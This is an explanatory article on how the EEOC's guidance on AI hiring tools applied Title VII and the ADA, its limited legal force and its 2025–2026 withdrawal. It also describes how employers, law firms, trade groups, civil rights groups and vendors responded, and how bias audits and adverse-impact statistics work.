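# How employers and HR software vendors responded to the EEOC's guidance on AI in hiring, and what legal weight it had

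## The EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms and its legal force

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the United States federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. In October 2021 it began an initiative on artificial intelligence in hiring, and in 2022 and 2023 it published two documents on how existing law applies to software that screens, scores or rejects job applicants. Both were technical assistance, which explains how the agency reads the law but creates no new legal duties. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, but the underlying law stayed in place. It also remained disputed whether an employer gains any protection by auditing a tool for bias, and whether the employer or the software vendor is legally responsible for a tool that discriminates.

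Most of the argument concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An employer can violate it through disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, or through disparate impact (also called adverse impact), which is using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer's intent. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. Hiring software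 can easily have the same effect, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can still rank people on characteristics correlated with race.

The EEOC (2021) announced its initiative on October 28, when Charlotte Burrows, then its chair, warned that the new tools could become "a high-tech pathway to discrimination." The agency planned to set up an internal working group, hold listening sessions, study how employers were adopting the tools, identify promising practices, and provide technical assistance. The plan did not include a binding rule. The agency had already held a public meeting on big data in employment in 2016 and trained its systemic investigators on AI during 2021.

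### The 2022 and 2023 documents

In the first document, issued on May 12, 2022, the EEOC described three ways an employer could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) with a hiring tool. The employer might fail to provide a reasonable accommodation, for instance by insisting on a keyboard test for an applicant with limited manual dexterity. It might screen out someone able to do the job, for instance by using a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, including an applicant whose gap came from medical treatment. Or it might use a tool whose questions amount to a disability inquiry or medical examination, which the ADA forbids before a job offer.

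The EEOC also cautioned employers about vendors who advertised a tool as "bias-free." Vendors usually use the phrase to mean that groups defined by race or sex pass at similar rates. Disabilities vary so much between people that a tool with acceptable group averages can still wrongly exclude a particular applicant.

The EEOC published the second document, *Select Issues* (2023), on May 18, 2023. It consists of seven questions and answers about Title VII and covers only how to tell whether a tool has a disparate impact. It does not address intentional discrimination, other discrimination statutes, or whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

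The main legal step, in the first answer, was to treat hiring software as a selection procedure under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines set out how employers should test and validate the procedures they use to choose among people. Validating a procedure means showing with evidence that it measures or predicts something the job needs. The guidelines define a selection procedure as any measure, or combination of measures, used as a basis for an employment decision. The EEOC reasoned that a résumé scanner, a chatbot or a video-interview score fits this definition whenever an employer uses it to make or inform such a decision, so the guidelines' calculations apply to it too.

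The EEOC gave the example of a personality test, scored by an algorithm, that 80 white and 40 Black applicants take. Of these, 48 white applicants and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group's applicants who pass the step, is 48/80 or 60% for white applicants and 12/40 or 30% for Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 30/60, or 50%. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, a ratio below 80% suggests adverse impact, and this test is well below that. To reach 80%, the Black selection rate would have had to be at least 48%, which in a group of 40 means 20 people passing instead of 12. The EEOC warned that passing the rule does not rule out adverse impact, and much of the later argument over bias audits depends on this point.

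A ratio of 50% does not by itself make the test unlawful. The EEOC said the employer could still defend the test as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." The agency interpreted this phrase from the statute to mean that the test is necessary to the safe and efficient performance of the job.

The EEOC wrote that an employer may in many cases be responsible for a tool that a vendor designed or runs. It suggested that employers ask the vendor, at a minimum, whether anyone had checked if the tool selected some groups at substantially lower rates. The employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong.

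The seventh answer went furthest. Developing an algorithm can produce several versions that work about equally well, and the agency said that an employer may face liability for passing over a less discriminatory version considered during development. Developers of machine-learning tools often have such near-equivalent alternatives and may keep records of them, while designers of paper tests seldom had them.

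### Statute, guidelines and technical assistance

The statute, Title VII, has the highest legal authority. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, two years after the Supreme Court had made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The Court had left the burden of persuasion with the worker even on the question of business justification, and Congress moved that burden to the employer. A claim now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026),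 a Justice Department opinion, accepts this sequence, though it attacks the EEOC's interpretation of these provisions at length.

The Uniform Guidelines rank below the statute, even though they are in the Code of Federal Regulations and the EEOC uses them to label a procedure with an adverse impact discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Under Title VII, Congress gave the EEOC power to issue only "suitable procedural regulations" (U.S. Code, *Regulations; conformity of regulations with administrative procedure provisions*). The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* likewise describes the agency's power to make binding rules under Title VII as limited to procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. On the substance of discrimination, the guidelines are therefore an interpretation that a court may or may not follow. Courts have often followed them, and in the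 1970s the Supreme Court gave the EEOC's earlier testing guidelines "great deference."

Technical assistance ranks last in legal force. The 2023 document stated that it did not have the force of law, did not bind the public, and was not new policy. According to its heading, the EEOC issued it "upon approval of the Chair," without a vote of the five-member Commission. The employment law firm Littler pointed out that the full Commission does not vote on technical assistance. The 2022 disability document had the same standing. The EEOC has the power to write binding rules under the ADA, but it did not use that power for hiring software.

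A document that binds nobody can still influence a judge. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) the Supreme Court held that a court may give an agency's reading respect in proportion to its power to persuade, which depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. The last factor once cost the EEOC a major case. In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976) the Court gave little weight to an EEOC guideline on pregnancy benefits, partly because it contradicted what the agency had said closer to the time Title VII passed. (Congress reversed the outcome for pregnancy two years later.)

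*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though the Court kept *Skidmore* respect and left room for statutes that expressly give an agency discretion. The decision changed little for the EEOC's Title VII documents. *Chevron* generally applied where Congress had given an agency power to make rules with the force of law, and Title VII gave the EEOC no such power over substantive matters. The 2023 document therefore had at most *Skidmore* weight even when it was issued.

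Even that weight came mostly from other sources. On selection rates and the four-fifths rule, the EEOC was restating the Uniform Guidelines and court decisions, which a judge can read directly. Its passages on vendors as agents and on rejected algorithms contained more of its own interpretation, so their withdrawal probably hurts plaintiffs somewhat. A lawyer can still quote the reasoning but can no longer present it as the EEOC's settled view.

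### Whether relying on the guidance was a defense

Title VII shields an employer from liability if it can prove that it relied in good faith on, and complied with, "any written interpretation or opinion of the Commission." This defense, found in the same section of the U.S. Code that limits the EEOC's rulemaking, holds even if the Commission later rescinds the interpretation or a court finds it invalid. If the 2023 document had qualified, an employer who followed it in 2024 could have used the defense years after the EEOC took the document down.

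The guidance was a web page that only the chair had approved, so it almost certainly did not qualify as an EEOC opinion on which employers may rely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Opinions—title VII* limits such reliance to three things: a letter entitled "opinion letter" that the EEOC's Legal Counsel, or in litigation its General Counsel, signs with the Commission's approval; matter that the EEOC publishes in the Federal Register and specifically designates as a written interpretation or opinion; and, in certain circumstances involving affirmative action, a Commission finding of no reasonable cause. The 2008 edition contains the same restriction, so it was long-standing by the time the EEOC wrote about algorithms.

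The statute requires a written interpretation "of the Commission," and the Commission never adopted this one. An employer might argue that the statute covers "any" written interpretation and that after *Loper Bright* a court owes the EEOC's narrower list no deference, but that argument doesn't address the lack of adoption. The document also gave employers little to conform to. The EEOC suggested questions for vendors and encouraged employers to analyze their own results, but it named no test that would make a tool lawful.

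Employers never had a reliance defense for hiring algorithms like the one they had under the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. The Commission expressly designated those guidelines a written interpretation and opinion under the statute, according to the text FindLaw reproduces. It voted to rescind them on June 29, 2026, and the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) explained that employers lost the defense for anything they do after the rescission. Earlier conduct keeps its protection under the statute.

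In *Formal Opinion Letters*, a page on how to request such a letter, the EEOC explains that relying on an EEOC opinion can be a defense under Title VII and the age discrimination statute. The ADA offers no such defense against disability claims, even if an employer follows an opinion that the full Commission has approved.

### The iTutorGroup settlement

The enforcement case that people most often associate with the initiative, the EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup, involved neither document. The agency sued on May 5, 2022, a week before it published the disability guidance. iTutorGroup was a group of companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way.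 According to the EEOC, one applicant was rejected when she gave her real birth date, then offered an interview when she reapplied with a later birth date. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000.

The software in this case allegedly compared each applicant's date of birth with a fixed cutoff, which takes one line of ordinary code, but commentators widely called the settlement the agency's first over AI discrimination. The claim was disparate treatment under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so nobody had to calculate a selection rate, validate a test or decide whether a vendor was an agent. The EEOC showed that it would sue over automated rejection, but no court considered its view of how disparate impact applies to software, because the claim did not depend on it.

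### The federal withdrawal, 2025 and 2026

The EEOC removed its AI guidance within days of the change of administration in January 2025, under a new acting chair, Andrea Lucas. The Title VII document could be taken down without a Commission vote because it had required only a chair's approval. Documents adopted by the full Commission were harder to undo because the president dismissed two commissioners that month, leaving the agency without a quorum. It regained one, with a Republican majority, in November 2025, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The removal did not change any legal duties for applicants or employers, but it took away an official explanation of those duties and signaled that the agency had other priorities.

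Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, had more practical effect. The president declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs kept their claims, but they lost the EEOC's help. A worker must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, and the agency can investigate the charge, demand records from the employer and sue in its own name. In September 2025 the EEOC moved to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact and to send the workers notices of their right to sue. They could still go to court, but at their own expense and without the agency's investigation. This is a particular handicap for applicants rejected by software, who normally see only their own rejection and have no access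 to other applicants' scores.

Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's sole Democratic appointee, made a related objection when the agency defended its decision to stop such investigations. She pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions, the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported.

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies customarily treat as binding, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office answered on June 9 that they were not. It reasoned that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, the Office argued, so an employer who fears liability for statistical disparities alone will adjust its decisions by race to remove them, and the government may not pressure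 private parties into discrimination that it could not practice itself. To avoid that conflict, the Office would treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. But New Haven lost because it had no strong basis in evidence for expecting disparate-impact liability, so the case also shows that Title VII already restrains employers who overcorrect. The Office acknowledged the holding in a footnote and replied that the pressure on employers still exists.

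The two readings treat the personality test with rates of 60% and 30% very differently. Under the EEOC's 2023 account, the employer would have to show that the test was necessary to safe and efficient performance of the job. Under the Office's reading, the applicants must first prove that the test itself, and no outside factor, caused the gap. The employer then only has to show that the test is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Applicants who propose a different algorithm must prove that it would be equally effective, taking cost into account, and they lose if that is reasonably debatable.

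On this view, the Office considered the Uniform Guidelines unlawful because they demand much more of an employer. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that test scores predict job performance, 19 for a study showing that a test samples the work itself, and 25 for one showing that a test measures an underlying trait. The complaint about complexity is fair, but the legal argument is weaker. A presumption that employment practices are job-related is hard to reconcile with the text of the 1991 Act, in which Congress used the word "necessity" and put the burden of demonstrating it on the employer.

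Courts do not have to accept the opinion. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advised that employers can still face disparate-impact liability, though readers should expect defendants to start using the Justice Department's arguments. The Office also expressly declined to address disparate impact under the age discrimination statute. This matters for hiring software because age claims are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading suit against a vendor.

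Federal agencies then began to dismantle the Uniform Guidelines. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its federal hiring rules effective July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept its requirement that federal hiring procedures be job-related and professionally developed. NT Lakis saw limited practical effect on private employers.

The EEOC split its own rescission into two parts, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins described in July. The agency placed the interpretive part, which contains the validation standards, at the final-rule stage, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. It planned to propose repealing the recordkeeping requirements separately and to take public comment. That repeal requires the additional steps because recordkeeping is one of the few subjects on which the EEOC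 can issue binding rules for employers under Title VII.

In October 2026 the EEOC sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the EEOC's version of the guidelines would still be formally in force.

A final rule would not change the plaintiff's claim or the employer's defense, which are both set by statute. Employers would still have to prove business necessity in court, but without the government's standard method for doing so, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins calls a "validation safe harbor." The firm considers it an open question whether courts would keep applying the guidelines' principles, which are supported by decades of testing science and Supreme Court precedent. It advised employers to keep their validation records.

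## What employers, their lawyers, trade associations and vendors said

Law firms that defend employers agreed that the EEOC's 2023 document left the law unchanged, but they told clients to act on it anyway. Constangy's *EEOC reminds employers that Title VII applies to AI* opens with "No breaking news here, folks," but the firm advised employers to monitor every tool and step in their selection procedures for adverse impact. *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which Jim Paretti wrote with Mrkonich and Ray at Littler, found no "particularly trenchant insight" in the document. Yet Paretti told SHRM, the human resources professional association, that the document was a "wake-up call to employers," too many of whom did not realize that old discrimination law covers new software.

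Both positions can be true because the likelihood that the EEOC will enforce the law can change while the law stays the same. An employer whose résumé screener rejected women at twice the rate of men, with no good business reason, could lose a Title VII suit before May 2023 as easily as after. The document showed employers that the agency was now looking at such tools and how it would measure them. The HR Policy Association, which represents senior HR executives at large companies, pointed out that EEOC investigators would use the guidance even though it was not binding.

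Seyfarth's *EEOC Issues Technical Assistance Guidance On The Use Of Advanced Technology Tools* (2023) explains that the agency would be interested in these tools because one disparate-impact case can cover a huge number of rejected applicants, which gives the EEOC "bang for the buck." The firm suggested that employers track any EEOC charges against them that mention technology.

Seyfarth also noted that many vendors and employers had used the four-fifths rule as the first threshold in their bias audits. Official questions and answers on the Uniform Guidelines supported this practice, stating that federal agencies would normally use only that rule unless an employer made large numbers of selections. In 2023, however, the EEOC stressed that passing it might not be enough. Seyfarth called this curious, given the agency's history of promoting the rule, and suggested that audits measure both statistical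 significance (whether a gap is unlikely to be due to chance) and practical significance (whether it is large enough to matter).

In SHRM's article, Bradford Newman of Baker McKenzie said that the HR managers and procurement staff who usually choose AI hiring tools do not understand the risks, and that vendors seldom disclose how they test. Erica Wilson of Fisher Phillips, also in the article, advised employers to test their tools "early and often."

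Law firms sell the compliance work they recommend, and their summaries sometimes made the EEOC's guidance sound stricter than it was. The EEOC wrote that employers "may want to ask" a vendor about selection rates, but Seyfarth wrote that the EEOC "suggests that employers must" ask. The firms mostly described the law accurately, but some of their urgency may have been meant to sell their services.

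### How to show that a tool is job-related

In the same SHRM article, Mark Girouard, a lawyer at Nilan Johnson Lewis in Minneapolis, made a more substantial criticism, that the guidance left open "the key question of how employers should establish" that AI tools are job-related. The gap in the EEOC's personality-test example is easy to compute, but the employer's defense depends on validation standards from 1978, which Girouard said "don't lend themselves neatly" to the new technologies.

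The 1978 standards work best for a fixed test whose link to the job a person can explain, such as a typing test for a typist. A machine-learning model may score applicants on combinations of features that nobody chose, and the vendor may retrain it after the validation study ends. An employer can still check whether high scorers turn out to be better workers, but it needs performance records for enough people hired through the tool, and those records don't show how rejected applicants would have done.

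In the document, the EEOC didn't explain what evidence would be enough for an employer willing to justify a tool, though it could fairly reply that justification was outside the document's scope and was the employer's burden anyway. Civil rights groups disagreed with employers' lawyers about most things, but in January 2024 they asked the EEOC for much the same detail, including how often an employer should retest a tool's validity and how to tell whether a less discriminatory alternative is equally valid.

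The EEOC did not supply it before taking the guidance down. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's 2026 opinion called the 1978 validation process "incomprehensible." The opinion's solution was to ask employers for much less evidence. Even aptitude tests would be presumed job-related, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an employer association's summary. If courts agreed, an employer would rarely have to show what its model measures, and Girouard's question would hardly matter. Until they do, an employer facing a private suit still has to answer that question.

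### Trade associations before the Title VII document

Trade associations made their main requests before the Title VII document appeared. In January 2023 the EEOC published a draft of its Strategic Enforcement Plan, which sets the agency's priorities for several years, and on January 31 it held a public hearing on AI and employment discrimination. Employer groups told the EEOC that if it meant to target AI bias, it should do more to teach companies how to prevent such bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Seek Clarity on AI Bias Ahead of EEOC Enforcement Push* (2023).

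The HR Policy Association asked for an "open and transparent process involving public comment from all stakeholders," so that any guidance would clarify employers' duties instead of complicating them further. It noted that only two of the hearing's 12 witnesses represented the business point of view. Commissioner Keith Sonderling objected that none of the 12 had ever designed, sold, bought or had to implement a workplace AI program. His objection was reasonable, because the people who run hiring systems know which records exist and which tests are feasible. The EEOC issued the Title VII document less than four months after the hearing, with only its chair's approval.

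*Testimony of Jordan Crenshaw* presented the US Chamber of Commerce's case at the hearing. Crenshaw accepted that Title VII and the ADA already applied to decisions made with AI. He argued that new regulation was not always the answer because companies also avoid legal risk for their own sake. He preferred voluntary standards and praised the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for drafting its AI risk framework through workshops and written comments. He discouraged blanket requirements for third-party audits because no standards or certification existed for the auditors.

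Crenshaw's best argument was that regulators should compare a tool with the human decision it replaces, which he called the human baseline. He argued that recruiters are biased too, so a flawed tool may still be an improvement. Title VII leaves only limited room for this argument. A court first compares how different groups fare under the tool, and an employer cannot defend a disparity by showing that its recruiters did worse. The comparison could still help the employer at the last step of the case, where the applicant must identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The applicant could not simply point to the old human process if that process was worse.

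The Consumer Data Industry Association (2023), whose members include credit bureaus and background-check companies, went further. It argued that automated tools can reduce human bias and widen access to jobs, and that the EEOC should look for actual discrimination instead of treating the technology with suspicion. It asked the agency to state that using AI does not in itself violate discrimination law, to rule out any adverse presumption against employers who use it, and to delete the part of the plan that made technology a priority.

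The first request was reasonable and required no concession from the EEOC, since using AI is not unlawful in itself. The association also wanted the term "automated systems" to exclude automated résumé searches for qualifications and any tool that does not produce a final employment decision. Those exclusions would have left out much of the software the EEOC was concerned about, even though a résumé search can eliminate most applicants before anyone makes a final hiring decision.

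### Civil rights groups

The EEOC kept technology as a priority in its final plan. Civil rights groups welcomed this in ACLU's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination* (2024), a letter that the Center for Democracy & Technology, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and three other organizations also signed. They called the technical assistance "an important first step" and urged the EEOC to turn it into formal guidance or rules with a vote of the full Commission. They argued that courts would then be more likely to adopt it and employers would have a stronger reason to follow it.

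Civil rights groups and trade associations both wanted a more formal process, but they wanted different results from it. The HR Policy Association hoped that public comment would keep the rules simple and flexible, while the civil rights groups hoped that a vote would make the rules harder to ignore. A vote could not have made the Title VII guidance binding, but it would have protected the guidance from rescission at least until the Commission regained its quorum in November 2025.

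A Commission vote on the document might well have failed when the EEOC issued it in May 2023. Paretti and colleagues noted that the Commission then had two Democrats, two Republicans and a vacancy. Democrats held a majority by the time the groups wrote, so their request was at least feasible.

The groups also wanted enforcement that did not wait for complaints, since applicants seldom know enough about a tool to file a useful charge. The ACLU and its co-signers asked for Commissioner charges, which a member of the EEOC can file to start an investigation. They also wanted guidance on when a vendor could be liable, arguing that pursuing the maker of a discriminatory tool is more efficient than pursuing its customers one at a time. Business groups fairly objected to investigations based on suspicion of a technology, but their preferred alternative, waiting for evidence of actual discrimination,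 works badly when only the employer and the vendor hold that evidence.

### Voluntary standards from vendors

Several large vendors responded to the same concerns with their own standards. In September 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works with companies on data policy, published best practices for AI in hiring with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday. Workday said they came from a yearlong partnership, so the work began before the EEOC issued its Title VII document.

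The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023) lists the EEOC's Title VII document first among the frameworks that informed it. It says developers and employers should both test for bias, usually by looking for disparate impact, and developers should either give employers the data they need for testing or run the tests for them. It also says organizations should not use AI secretly in hiring or advertise a tool as "bias-free," a phrase the EEOC had criticized in 2022, and calls for "extreme caution" with tools that analyze faces, voices or emotions.

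These practices are sensible, and on disclosure to applicants they ask for more than the EEOC did in its Title VII document. They are also voluntary, and several are heavily qualified. For example, developers should assess their tools "to the best of their ability." Workday told customers that the standards reflected the "shared responsibility" of developers and employers, a position that is defensible but also suits a vendor. The companies had a commercial motive too. In a discussion that ADP published, a speaker who had helped develop the standards said that companies able to meet them could tell potential clients so. Customers may benefit from this competition, but the standards give rejected applicants no legal claim against a vendor that fails to meet them.

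Gray and Rice (2026) updated the standards for the Future of Privacy Forum in August 2026, in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, with help from experts at Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday. By then, the guidance that had informed the standards was gone. The updated standards still recommend testing for bias "even when not legally required," and they list the four-fifths rule as one technique among several. Their main sources are now NIST, international technical standards, the European Union's AI Act and state laws. Gray and Rice also acknowledge that an early screen can decide the outcome for the applicants it removes, which is the problem with the consumer data industry's proposed definition.

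### SHRM's reporting and its own positions

SHRM appears on both sides of this debate mainly because it both lobbies and publishes news. The criticisms in its May 2023 article came from the outside lawyers it quoted, so they are not evidence that SHRM opposed the guidance or shared Girouard's view of it.

SHRM took positions of its own in two later documents. In October 2025, its chief executive and its head of government affairs wrote to congratulate Brittany Panuccio on her confirmation as an EEOC commissioner (Taylor and Dickens 2025). They mentioned that the agency was exploring "the impact of emerging technologies" and said they hoped for continued dialogue. They did not mention AI by name or take a position on the guidance that the EEOC had removed nine months earlier.

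In its 2026 comments on the EEOC's draft Strategic Plan, a management plan for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, SHRM asked for more plain-language guidance and technical assistance, including additional resources on AI and other emerging technologies, according to its August 10 report. It also wanted the EEOC to make any changes to the Uniform Guidelines through formal notice and public comment. The report does not mention asking for the return of the 2023 document, but SHRM was asking for the same kind of help.

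SHRM's requests seem to have had little effect. The law firm Jackson Lewis found no performance measure or priority on AI in the EEOC's new plan. The agency had also already placed its rescission of the interpretive part of the guidelines at the final-rule stage. In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, counted only 23 comments on the draft and blamed the shortened comment period.

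### Advice after the withdrawals

Most of the law firms' advice after the withdrawals repeated what they had said in 2023, that the law had not changed. Reed Smith said this of the Justice Department's opinion. Christopher Patrick, a Jackson Lewis lawyer quoted by SHRM, gave the practical reasons: private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts continue to cite the Uniform Guidelines. DLA Piper told employers in its *US federal* update to continue monitoring for adverse impact.

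Seyfarth Shaw gave the fullest reasons for expecting less risk from the federal government. In its 2026 report on EEOC litigation, the firm told employers to expect the agency to retreat from disparate-impact cases over hiring. The EEOC had also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, whom the firm considered critical to proving unintentional discrimination by AI, so a later change of policy would not immediately restore the agency's capacity.

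This forecast is compatible with the advice to keep testing, because it concerns the EEOC, while the other firms were mostly thinking of private suits. Some commentary did not clearly separate EEOC action from private suits. National Law Review's *Is Disparate Impact Dead?* (2026) described a "massive shift in employer liability" in its headline. An employer that stopped testing because of that headline would be relying on courts to adopt the Justice Department's reading.

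The opinion made it harder for employers to decide whether to test their tools, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported. An employer that finds a gap and ignores it leaves a record that rejected applicants can use against it. If it changes the tool to close the gap, applicants who would have passed the old version may accuse it of disparate treatment, a complaint with which the Justice Department now openly sympathizes. Paretti and colleagues had warned of this conflict in 2023, when they advised employers to review any such change closely with counsel.

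## Bias audits and whether testing protects an employer

Employers who decided to test a hiring tool had several options. The cheapest is a questionnaire asking the vendor how it tested the tool and what it found. An adverse-impact analysis compares the selection rates of different groups, preferably among the employer's own applicants. A validation study checks whether the tool's scores predict job performance. A bias audit is usually an adverse-impact analysis by an outside firm. It therefore doesn't usually test whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that picked people at random would normally do well on it. An employer's lawyers can commission any of this work in the hope that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, will keep the results out of court.

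Much of this depends on the contract with the vendor. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools can proceed as class action* advised employers to ask how vendors test for bias and to require contractual assurances about nondiscrimination and data transparency. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) recommended negotiating for the employer's own applicant and scoring data as well as the vendor's test results. The data are more useful than an assurance because an employer needs them to run its own analysis.

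Surveys give a better idea of how many employers use AI than of how many test it. According to Rework, a business software company, SHRM's December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals found that 62% of organizations used AI somewhere but only 39% used it in HR. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) reports that 46% expected to use it in HR during 2026. Littler's May 2026 survey found a higher figure, 54% (Littler, 2026). Its sample probably explains some of the difference. CHRO Association's *AI governance is employers' top worry for 2026, above DEI and immigration* reports that 62% of the 303 responses came from general counsel or in-house lawyers and 55% from companies with more than 5,000 employees. The HR figures cover all uses of AI in HR, so the share using it to screen applicants is presumably lower.

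Littler found that 68% of respondents had a formal AI policy, 55% had a review process for AI tools, and 45% had due diligence procedures for AI vendors. An employer could have all three without comparing its applicants' pass rates. In a survey by Fuel50, which sells HR software, 38% of respondents said they require bias testing before deployment, but requiring a test does not show that it was done. The website State of AI reports SHRM's finding that 57% of HR professionals in states with AI employment rules did not know the rules existed, and only 12% had put compliance policies in place.

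### How an audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the kind of testing that the EEOC only encouraged. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes a test for disparate impact. Since July 2023, employers using a covered tool for jobs in the city have needed an audit from the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

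The auditor first collects records of how the tool treated real applicants, or test data if there are too few records. The auditor then sorts applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.80.

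Suppose a tool advances 240 of 600 men and 140 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 35/40, or about 0.88. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 140/600, or 23%, and their ratio would fall to 0.58. If all 200 were women who advanced, women would have the higher rate, 340/600 or 57%, and the men's ratio would be 0.71.

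*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined how much missing demographic data could change the results of published New York audits. The researchers collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% lacked sex or race data for some applicants. Where audits disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under the extreme assumption that all those applicants belonged to the group in question. Under the more realistic assumption that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was still 28%.

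Using the median to audit scoring tools causes a separate problem, because few employers advance exactly the top half of their applicants. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the rates are 13% and 7%, and the published audit would not show the resulting ratio of 0.54.

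Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors used this discretion badly. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used fake applicant scores generated with a random-number function, and another whose test data gave every group an identical selection rate.

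### When the two statistical tests disagree

The four-fifths rule measures the relative size of a gap between two groups' pass rates. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. To run one, an analyst divides the difference between the pass rates by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce. With a combined pass rate *p* and groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 1977, courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

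| Applicants in each group | Pass rates | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 7.1 |
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | about 0.9 |

In the first case, the combined pass rate is 47.5% and the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The 5-point gap is about seven times the standard error, so chance would almost never produce it. The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, but 500 fewer people advance from one group than would have at the other group's rate.

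In the second case the tool fails the four-fifths rule badly, but the number of people who passed differs by only two between the groups. The 20-point gap in pass rates is smaller than its standard error, which is about 22 points. If one more person from the group with the lower pass rate had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

With enough applicants, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, so a large vendor has a reason to prefer the four-fifths rule. A small employer has a reason to prefer the significance test, which it will nearly always pass. An audit that reports only one of the two can make a tool look better than it is. Neither test shows whether a gap comes from the tool or from real differences in the applicants' qualifications.

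### Pooled results and what vendors promised

The city allows auditors to pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but it can hide what happens at a particular company. Suppose a vendor's customers together received 10,000 applications from men and 10,000 from women, and 5,000 men and 4,700 women passed. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.94. One of those customers might have had 500 male and 500 female applicants and passed 200 of the men and 120 of the women, a ratio of 0.60. That employer could post the vendor's 0.94 without knowing its own ratio.

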